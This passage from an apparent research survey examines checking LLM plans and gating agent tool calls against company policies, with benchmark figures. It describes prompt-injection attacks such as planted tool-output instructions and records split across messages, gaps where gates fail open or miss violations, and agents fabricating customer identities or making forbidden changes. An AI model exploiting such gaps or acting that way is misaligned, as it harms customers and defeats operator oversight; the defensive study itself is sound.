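Now suppose that the checker accepts every correct plan and 10 percent of the wrong ones. On each try, it accepts a correct plan with probability 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The share of accepted plans that are correct is therefore 0.3 / 0.37, or 81 percent, however many tries the loop allows. With a limit of five tries, the loop returns a correct plan in 73 percent of cases, a wrong plan in 17 percent and no plan in 10 percent.

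Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. Let a be the chance that a proposal is both right and accepted, and s the chance that the checker accepts it at all. The chance of ending with a right plan within N tries is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

which can never exceed a / s. This limit depends on the model as well as the checker. If the model is right only 3 percent of the time, the same checker lets through so many wrong plans that only 24 percent of the accepted ones are right. An imperfect checker is therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems.

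A model's repeated tries at a problem are not independent, because it tends to fail on the same problems again. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27 percent per try on Iyengar's sample of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce a right answer to 96 percent of them. The model's success rates on each problem give only 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of them. LLM judges also repeat one another's mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges can lower the share of accepted answers that are right, if it increases false accepts by a larger factor than correct ones. Iyengar found this on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

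On an impossible task every proposal is wrong, so retries can only raise the chance of a false accept. If the checker independently passes a fraction f of wrong plans, the chance that it accepts at least one in k tries is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a checker wrongly accepts each invalid plan with probability f = 0.1, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 41 percent after five invalid plans, 65 percent after ten and 88 percent after twenty. With an exact checker the chance stays at zero, but if every proposed plan is invalid, the loop runs until its budget is gone. The user still doesn't know whether a valid plan exists, because VAL can reject each proposed plan but can't prove that there is no valid one.

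Older models seldom recognised that a planning task was impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each on 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9 percent. They wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts.

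These four models were not trained to reason at length before answering, but that training may not be enough to solve the problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of question about planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is possible and what it changes. They made little difference to answers about whether a state or goal can be reached at all, which a model must judge to recognise an impossible task. The largest commercial models may do better.

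### Self-review compared with an exact checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, ICLR 2025) compared an exact checker with a model that reviews its own answers. It used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so its scores are out of date. The comparison is still useful because the same model produced the answers in every condition.

The researchers used 100 problems of each of four kinds. One was the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The others were graph colouring, the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of Blocksworld's actions and facts with unrelated words. Self-review and checker feedback could continue for up to 15 rounds. The last two columns of the table show results when the model received the original prompt again after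 each failure, with no feedback and no record of its earlier answers.

| Problem | One try | Self-review | Exact checker says only "wrong" | Exact checker names first error | Exact checker, same prompt, 15 tries | Exact checker, same prompt, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
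| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

GPT-4 did worse with self-review than with a single try on three of the four problems. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, this was mainly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. Self-review raised its success rate in Blocksworld, where it rejected only 15 percent of correct plans, though it accepted 19 percent of wrong ones.

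From the columns without feedback, Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement comes from making enough guesses and having a sound checker pick out a right one. On three of the problems, 25 retries without feedback did better than any kind of feedback. Without a checker, choosing the most common of 15 answers was hardly better than trying once.

Blocksworld fits this conclusion less well. Success there rose by 47 points when the checker reported the first error, but by only 32 points with 25 plain retries, so feedback clearly helped, even though most of the gain was possible without it. The same kind of message was useless in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 could act on an unmet condition only when the words had their usual meaning. Each plain retry also uses fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

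Later work at Google DeepMind got much better results from self-review. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, listed every action's preconditions in the prompt and told the model to check the actions in order and work out the state after each one, as VAL does. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8 to 89.3 percent on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In another Blocksworld test, a majority vote over five self-reviews did almost as well as feedback from VAL. These models also date from 2024. The gain was smaller on a difficult set of delivery problems, where the score rose from 18.9 to 32.8 percent, and the smaller model Gemma-2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

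GPT-4's failure therefore does not extend to all language models. But a reviewer that is usually right still makes some errors, so the retry arithmetic applies. The method also requires a complete description of the actions. If that description exists in a formal language, VAL can do the same check exactly and with far less computation.

### Travel plans and calendars

TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, is closer to an office task. The model receives data on flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and must write an itinerary that stays within a budget and other limits. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on 180 TravelPlanner queries for at most ten rounds each. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4 to 20.6 percent, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0 to 5 percent.

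With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the researchers ran each group of critics alone. Checking only the itinerary's format gave 1.1 percent, checking only explicit limits, such as the budget and room type, gave 1.6 percent, and checking only common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, gave 2.8 percent. All three groups together gave 5 percent. A loop that leaves out some critics can return an itinerary that breaks the rules those critics check.

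A larger study, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), added three domains from the Natural Plan benchmark. In trip planning, the model has to find a route through three to ten cities using direct flights. In meeting planning, it has to schedule meetings with as many friends as possible across a city, and in calendar scheduling, it has to find a time when everyone is free. The table shows success with one prompt and with up to ten rounds of the loop.

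| Domain | Problems | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

These scores are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models. The loop helped every model in every domain, but by very different amounts. It helped little when the model rarely proposed a correct plan. On the 200 ten-city trips, for example, GPT-4o went from 0 successes to 6, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8 to 15.

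Several changes to how the model searched improved results more than detailed criticism did. In calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini, naming the first error worked about as well as listing them all, and both worked better than a bare rejection. Asking for several proposals at once raised the success rate after ten rounds from 61.6 to 87.4 percent. In TravelPlanner, removing hotels from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21 to 36 percent.

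Gundawar and colleagues say every plan the loop returns is guaranteed correct, but the guarantee covers only the requirements that the critics check. In meeting planning, the only critic besides the format check looks for conflicts of time and place, so a schedule for meeting one friend passes even if it was possible to meet five. As with shortest plans, confirming that a schedule is the best possible is harder than confirming that it works.

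The critics were also the benchmarks' own scoring code, so any mistake in that code affects both the gate and the score. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling (2024)* makes the same point about programming tests. That study used stricter tests to grade programs than to select them. If it had used the same tests for both, incorrect programs that passed the selection tests would have counted as successes.

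### What newer models achieve unaided

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. Part of their evidence came from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems with exact definitions. The best of six models, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59 percent of 600 Blocksworld problems, but no model solved more than 4.3 percent of the Mystery versions, which change the names used in the problems. Changing the names makes no difference to a classical planner, a search program built for such problems, so the researchers concluded that the models were probably recalling plans they had seen rather than working them out. They also argued that a system that spends the same time on every token, the unit of text a model produces, cannot be doing principled reasoning.

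Models that write out long chains of reasoning have since changed the results. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* reported success rates of 63.4 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking and OpenAI's o1 on its set of planning domains. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, then ran a much harder test, for which they generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks and could require more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most 5 blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked the plans.

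| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

When tasks used ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of them than the planner, which had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory for each task. Results differed widely between domains. Gemini solved all 45 tasks about collecting and using spanners, compared with the planner's 30, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with the planner's 31. When the names were random, Gemini still recognised four of the eight domains in its reasoning text, so training on similar problems may have helped there. In the other four domains, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, which is hard to explain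 by recall alone.

Results on PlanBench itself are less clear. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, unaided, solved 97 to 99 percent of the problems in each of four domains, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 solved 7 to 49 percent unaided, but 90 to 100 percent when it translated each problem into PDDL, revised the translation using a validator's error messages, and left the planning to a classical planner.

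In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 84 and 98 percent on the three Natural Plan domains without help. GPT-5.4 scored 83 percent on calendars and 85 percent on meetings but only 5 percent on trips, where La Malfa and colleagues found the benchmark's rule for counting travel days ambiguous. All these figures are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues because a language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers. When it graded the same answers three times, the success rate varied by as much as 12 points.

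Adding a classical planner can also make results worse. On long Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes to marked places, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78 percent unaided but only 20 percent when it had to translate them into PDDL first. A planner solves the problem as written, so a faulty translation can make it fail on a puzzle that the model would have solved by itself.

The claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for classical planning problems. The argument that they cannot plan because they spend constant time on each token is also weak for models that can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

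The claim that language models' plans need checking has held up much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro found no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. A language model that fails can return an invalid plan that looks like any other, whereas a classical planner returns no plan. Models also often fail on long tasks with many tools. In *PlanBench-XL (2026)*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a success rate of 77 percent, and most other models were below 60 percent.

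As models improve, checking becomes less a way to raise the success rate and more a way to catch rare errors. If a model is right 97 percent of the time, even perfect checking and unlimited retries can add only three percentage points. Without a check, however, the agent would act on three wrong plans in every hundred. A checker that passes 10 percent of wrong plans would cut this to about three in every thousand accepted plans. If the errors cluster in a few hard tasks, the accepted plans for those tasks will be wrong much more often than this average.

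For problems already written in PDDL, a classical planner usually still needs fewer computing resources than a language model. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiments, the planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that planners are far more efficient where they apply. They argue for LLM-Modulo because some problems have requirements that a planner's language can't express but a set of separate critics can check.

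### Free retries in a given world

In the puzzle experiments, the checker had a correct description of the world, which a checker for a company's systems may lack. A rejected plan also wasted only computing time. GPT-4 could propose 24 wrong Blocksworld plans and still succeed on the 25th, because no block had moved.

In one part of their study, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had agents act step by step in a simulated world and ended each attempt at the first impossible action. The best success rate on solvable tasks fell from 77.5 percent for complete plans to 40 percent, although an agent could have worked out a full plan before acting. The agents looked at the current state before only 7 percent of their actions, despite advice to do so when unsure.

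Having a second call to the same model review each action before it ran did not help. Impossible actions ended 66 percent of attempts with this reviewer and 67 percent without it, and many more attempts ran out of steps because each rejection used one up. The researchers recommend replacing the reviewer with a sound validator, which would reject impossible actions before they could end an attempt, but they did not test whether the agents would then find valid actions. Even in this stricter test, actions had exactly the effects the validator predicted, and failed attempts had no consequences outside the test.

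## Experiments that check every tool call against rules

A wrong tool call can cancel a customer's flight, unlike a wrong plan in a puzzle. Several research groups have tested agents that work for simulated companies, checking each tool call against rules before it runs. They counted how many violations the checks stopped and how many tasks the agents still finished.

### The simulated companies

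Most of these experiments use tau-bench, a benchmark from 2024, or its successor, tau2-bench. The agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. It uses tools to read and change the company's database, and it must follow a written policy. Another language model plays the customer and follows private instructions, for example to demand a refund to a different account. The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. tau2-bench adds a telecom company whose customers have their own tools for changing their phone settings.

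When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that a correct run would have produced. This catches an agent that cancels a ticket it should have left alone. It can miss an agent that makes the requested address change without first verifying the user's identity, because the database still ends up correct. An agent can therefore pass these benchmarks without acting safely, and some researchers also search the trace for broken rules.

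The tools themselves enforce some of the policy, but some enforce more than others. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) compares a retail cancellation tool with an airline one. The retail tool returns an error unless the order is still pending and the reason is valid. The airline tool may check only that the reservation exists, so an agent that cancels a non-refundable ticket gets the same reply as one that cancels a refundable ticket.

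### How a per-call gate works

In *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the trigger is any bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The software connects to the agent at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent declares the task finished.

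A rule can respond by stopping the agent, running a fixed action, asking the user to decide, or prompting the model to examine its own plan. The last response leaves the decision to the model, so it has the weaknesses of self-review.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run a program in response to 422 of them. The rules triggered on 333 of these programs. Most of the other 89 belonged to two categories in which the agent had left out the flaw it was asked to write. But the rules also missed 22 of the 25 programs in a category about side channels, through which a program leaks information indirectly. Acting as the user, the researchers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run. The rules inspect the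 text of the program, so for arbitrary code they can't catch every risky program without also flagging some safe ones.

Many company policies concern the order of events and facts in the database, which a check of one call's text can't settle. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system for such rules. One of its retail rules covers looking up an order. Before the call, the agent must have looked up a customer by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the customer it returned must be the owner of the order. The check works as follows:

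1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. Agent-C checks the type of each argument and makes the model rewrite any that is wrong.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the facts that the rules need from the company's database.
3. It translates the rules, the earlier calls and the proposed call into one logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula involving numbers or text can be true, then examines it.
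4. If the formula can be true, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call from the model's output and the model writes another.

The formula can be true exactly when some continuation of the run would still obey every rule. A rule that an opened file must later be closed therefore doesn't stop the agent from opening one. If the agent finishes without closing it, Agent-C ends the run with an error. Agent-C can't make the agent close the file, the limit that Schneider proved for monitors. It rejects a call unless the solver finds that the formula can be true, so it fails closed if, for instance, the solver runs out of time.

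Deleting part of a model's output requires its next-token probabilities, which vendors of closed models don't fully provide. For those models, Agent-C waits for a complete call and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. The open model Qwen3-8B finished 42.1 percent of retail tasks with partial deletion and 36.5 percent with repeated prompting.

The table shows compliance and safe success rates on ordinary tasks. With Agent-C, every run kept to the encoded rules.

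| Agent | Company | Runs within policy, no gate | Safe success, no gate | Safe success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

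The gate helped the weakest model most, because that model broke the most rules. Newer models have since replaced all three. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29 percent of these tasks without the gate and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, the gate increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

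In the same study, AgentSpec kept only 65 to 86 percent of ordinary runs within the policy. Kamath and colleagues say this difference is partly because systems like AgentSpec can't express conditions on the state of the tools. But they wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, so its developers might have gotten better results.

Agent-C's perfect score also depends on where the evidence for its rules comes from. Some actions require the customer's consent, so the researchers added a tool that the agent calls to record an approval in the trace. A rule that checks for this record shows only that the agent reported an approval, which the customer may never have given.

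### Silent errors at the airline

Reddy and colleagues studied what happens when tools don't block rule violations. They ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, five times on each of tau2-bench's 50 airline tasks. In 78 percent of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error, so an operator reading the transcript would see an ordinary conversation that ended with a confirmation.

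The researchers added four short programs that each read the proposed call and the database, then allow the call or reject it with a reason. The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. When they repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, it rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five of the original runs rose from 8 to 26 percent, which matters to a company that runs each task only once.

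Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate rejected something. On those 26 tasks, success rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighted by the number of tasks, the two changes add up to the whole gain:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points.

Reddy and colleagues then audited the rejections against a reference solution for each task, counting a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided the call. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth candidate gate for basic economy tickets, which they had left out of the main experiment. The last column shows how overall success changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

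| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the fare rules | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy rules | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

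Success fell only when the researchers removed the cancellation gate, and they conclude that this gate produced nearly all of the gain. The audit's precision results support this conclusion better than the removal test does, because removing the gate lowered success by only 2 points of a gain of about 12. Removing the passenger gate, which never made a mistake, raised success by 4 points, so the test may be too noisy to show how much each gate contributed.

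The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes and stopped only two bad ones. Like the cancellation gate, it is a deterministic program that applies a written rule, but its author had encoded the rule badly. The researchers found the error only when they compared the gate's decisions with correct solutions.

A gate is especially useful when a customer lies. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 runs in each setting, while agents without it did so at most once in 16 runs. The gate helps because it uses facts from the database instead of the customer's claims.

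The study has several limitations. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, and the runs with new seeds repeated those tasks. The reason given with a rejection may have helped the agent as much as the block did. The gates are also fail-open, so if one crashes, the call goes ahead. This keeps bugs in the gates from stopping legitimate work, but it means a gate can guarantee that a forbidden change never happens only while its code runs without error.

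In a trial on eight retail tasks where the tools already enforced the policy, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with the gates. The difference could be chance, and the researchers traced most of it to a bug that rejected corrected calls. On the airline tasks, success with the stronger model GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated this part of the experiment. The gates rejected at least one call in 43 of the model's 250 runs, so it was still attempting forbidden changes.

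### A gate with a proof behind it

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) did more to make the gate itself trustworthy. In *LEANGUARD*, they wrote the policies of all three tau2-bench companies in Lean 4, a programming language also used to check mathematical proofs by computer. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The final version has 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines.

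LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. A permit marks a call as belonging to an allowed class, and a call without a permit fails. A requirement adds a condition, for instance that the customer owns the order. A forbid blocks a call outright. For a proposed call in context c, which includes the database and the history, the gate computes

allow ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ p₂(c) ∨ …) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ ¬f₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree(c),

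where the p are the permits that apply to the call, the r are the requirements and the f are the forbids. At least one permit must hold, every requirement must hold, and no forbid may hold.

The last term makes the gate fail-closed. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments to accounts marked as stolen, but the mark is missing from the database. If a program treated the missing mark as false, the negation in the formula would turn it into a reason to allow the payment. LeanGuard instead treats missing or malformed data as an error and denies the call.

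Rules can refer to the past through three operators. "Previous" means that something was true at the last relevant event, "once" means that it happened at some earlier time, and "since" means that a condition has held continuously from an earlier event until now. Whoever writes a rule can limit each operator to a time window or to events about one order or customer. If a rule requires the agent to read an order before changing it, limiting the rule to that order ensures that reading a different one doesn't satisfy it.

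In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wants to exchange an item, and a tool's output contains a planted instruction to bill the difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the agent's call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. The agent asks the customer, who confirms on a separate screen, and the corrected call passes. The confirmation works only once and only for that exact exchange. LeanGuard also records each call before it runs, so if a refund times out and nobody knows whether it went through, the agent cannot issue it again.

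The researchers proved that whenever the gate allows a call, the call satisfies the formula under a separate mathematical definition of the operators. The proof rules out mistakes in the program that evaluates the rules. It assumes that the software connecting LeanGuard to the database reports the facts correctly, that every consequential call passes through the gate, and that the rules express the right policy. It also doesn't cover how consent is determined from the conversation. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong, including one approval that ignored the customer's payment limit.

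Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model did each task once without a gate, once with a gate that returned only a notice that the call had not run, and once with a gate that also returned the broken rule and a hint.

| Company | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
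| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without a gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they carried out none, as the design ensures. When refusals came with reasons, the overall success rate fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. The drop with refusals without reasons was too large to be chance.

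The average hides a loss of about eight points in retail, where Reddy and colleagues had also found no gain. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so an extra gate has fewer violations to prevent and can still block legitimate work. One LeanGuard rule, which lets the agent modify each retail order only once, is stricter than the benchmark's policy and blocked 158 calls. Sankar and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss this rule caused.

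The experiment also tested two other safeguards on the same tasks. ToolSafe uses a trained model to judge each call, and Progent applies symbolic limits to what each tool may do. Forbidden changes occurred in 22 runs with ToolSafe and 36 with Progent, neither significantly different from the 28 without a gate. The comparison favours LeanGuard because its own rules defined what counted as forbidden, but it shows that installing a safeguard doesn't by itself enforce a particular policy.

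### Stopping attacks by withholding permission

The same researchers tested LeanGuard against attacks using DTap, a benchmark that gives agents both ordinary tasks and prompt injections. Direct attacks put the harmful instruction in the prompt, while indirect attacks hide it in material the agent reads. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent and of indirect attacks from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. The success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

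The permissions that the researchers granted explain most of this fall. Each agent could read the customer's records and public data, but it had no right to change anything and no way to obtain approval. It could not make a booking, place a trade or send an email, whoever asked for it. Sankar and colleagues examined the 1,918 ordinary cases that agents solved without the gate and failed with it:

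| First obstacle | Cases |
|---|---|
| The gate refused to register a patient in the medical tasks | 992 |
| The task needed another change that the agent had no right to make | 810 |
| The gate could not determine what the call would do | 67 |
| Other missing or faulty data | 36 |
| None; the runs differed by chance | 13 |

Even without the medical tasks, success on ordinary tasks fell from 60.2 to 24.3 percent. The exception was telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes. Success there stayed at 75 percent while direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, so the gate does not have to stop ordinary work. But the telecom result doesn't show how well LeanGuard would distinguish a customer's booking from an attacker's if the agent were allowed to make both.

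Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, propose a score for exactly that ability. Each test pairs a forbidden use of some information with a permitted use that the task requires. Let D be 1 if the forbidden use goes through and A be 1 if the permitted use succeeds. The score is

C = (1 − D) × A,

so a gate earns the point only if it stops the first and allows the second. A read-only agent has D = 0 and A = 0 on any pair of changes, and its score is zero even though it blocks every attack. In one of their experiments, a filter that looked only for sensitive types of content usually kept the forbidden value from leaving, yet never scored a point, because it held back the permitted value too. Linking each permission to a particular record, and enforcing it in ordinary software, raised the score to about 99 percent.

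Their work also shows a weakness of checking items one at a time. They divided a protected record among several messages, none of which contained enough to identify it. The gate let through 413 of 480 forbidden uses when it examined each message separately, and none when it examined them all together. Either way, 459 of 480 permitted uses succeeded. The researchers built these cases to demonstrate the problem, so the figures don't indicate how often it arises in practice. A gate that checks each call against a history, like LeanGuard, can in principle catch such combinations, but only if someone has written a rule that covers them.

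LeanGuard blocked any call whose effects it could not determine. It blocked 5,792 such calls in the DTap tasks, and 2,728 of them were general shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict for theoretical reasons. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks that needed no tool call, the success rate fell only from 41.0 to 30.2 percent.

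### The verifier tax

One study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the encouraging results. The researchers ran 2,970 episodes of tau-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared a plain agent with two designs that add a planner and a verifier. In one of these designs, the verifier is also given the company's rules.

The verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden proposals, but safe success stayed below 5 percent in most settings and never exceeded 5.3 percent. The results section defines the 94 percent as the chance that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal, so the abstract is right to apply it to actions, and the introduction and conclusion are wrong to apply it to episodes. The difference matters because an agent that makes many forbidden proposals can have most of them blocked and still break a rule in nearly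 every episode.

These verifiers did not guarantee that every tool call followed the rules. The same language model acted as planner, agent and verifier, so it was reviewing its own work. The system also let the last proposal through after three rejections in one turn. This second flaw had little effect. It occurred in only 28 episodes, and recalculating the results as if the system had stopped after the third rejection removed only one success.

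Two other facts account for more of the low scores. First, the plain agents had safe success rates of only 0 to 2.6 percent, so the verifier can't have caused the problem. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, adding a verifier raised the rate from 0.7 to about 5 percent. Second, the verifier's instructions allowed the most common violation, the use of invented data. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 94 percent of its retail episodes. In one, a customer declined to give personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The verifier had instructions to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such tools to identify the customer.

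Agent-C's rule for retail orders might not stop this trick either, because it requires a successful lookup of the order's owner but does not check whether the customer supplied the email address. The two studies count different things as violations, which partly explains how one can report 100 percent compliance and the other almost no safe success on the same benchmark. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain earlier in the session. An ordinary program could check this exactly, but they did not test the gate.

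The "tax" in the title is the overhead of the extra model calls. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent; for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 to 90,100 per episode. The increase includes the planner's tokens, and the researchers did not test a planner without a verifier, so the overhead of verification alone is unknown. Rules written in ordinary code avoid most of this overhead. Reddy and colleagues' gates make no model calls, and AgentSpec's conditions take milliseconds to check.

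### After a call is blocked

In all of these experiments, stopping a forbidden call was easier than getting the agent back to a permitted way of finishing the task. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' gates repeatedly rejected the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five runs without finding an alternative. Soteria checks the whole plan in advance, which is meant to avoid such dead ends.

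In LeanGuard's logs, agents that received a bare refusal went on to meet the missing requirement and complete the action in 34 of 620 cases (5.5 percent). When the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, they did so in 48 of 526 cases (9.1 percent). Blocked calls also fell from 983 to 719 with these explanations, because agents repeated themselves less often. About three quarters of the episodes with a recovered action ended in success, compared with 35 percent of those with a denied call and no recovery.

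These recovery rates look worse than they are. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have put them right:

| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool that it actually has | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different arguments in the same call | 252 |
| Nothing; the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
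| Nothing; the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 344 cases, about a fifth of the total, there was nothing to recover, and the right response was not to take the action. Many of the 534 wrong tools were for settings on the customer's own phone, which the agent can only ask the customer to change.

Sah and colleagues report recovery rates between about 21 percent and almost zero, but their agents seldom succeeded even when nothing went wrong. The success rate was 21.3 percent in episodes without any rejection or tool error, 18.7 percent in episodes with only a rejection, and 7.7 percent in episodes with both. A rejection alone therefore lowered success only slightly on average, but a rejection combined with tool errors lowered it substantially. More attempts would hardly have helped, because in the episodes that reached three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time.

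Designers also have to choose what the system does when the agent runs out of attempts. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested gates that return a reason, allow a limited number of retries, and then block the call for good and send a person an alert with the full history. On their benchmark of 580 scenarios, the gates recovered 19.9 percent of failures and wrongly interfered with 0.5 percent of correct behaviour. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, a company whose agent platform is one of the three in the benchmark. The researchers also found that 52 to 57 percent of the stronger models' failures came from leaving out a required call. A gate that only examines proposed calls can't detect a missing one, so one of their three checks is specifically for skipped tools.

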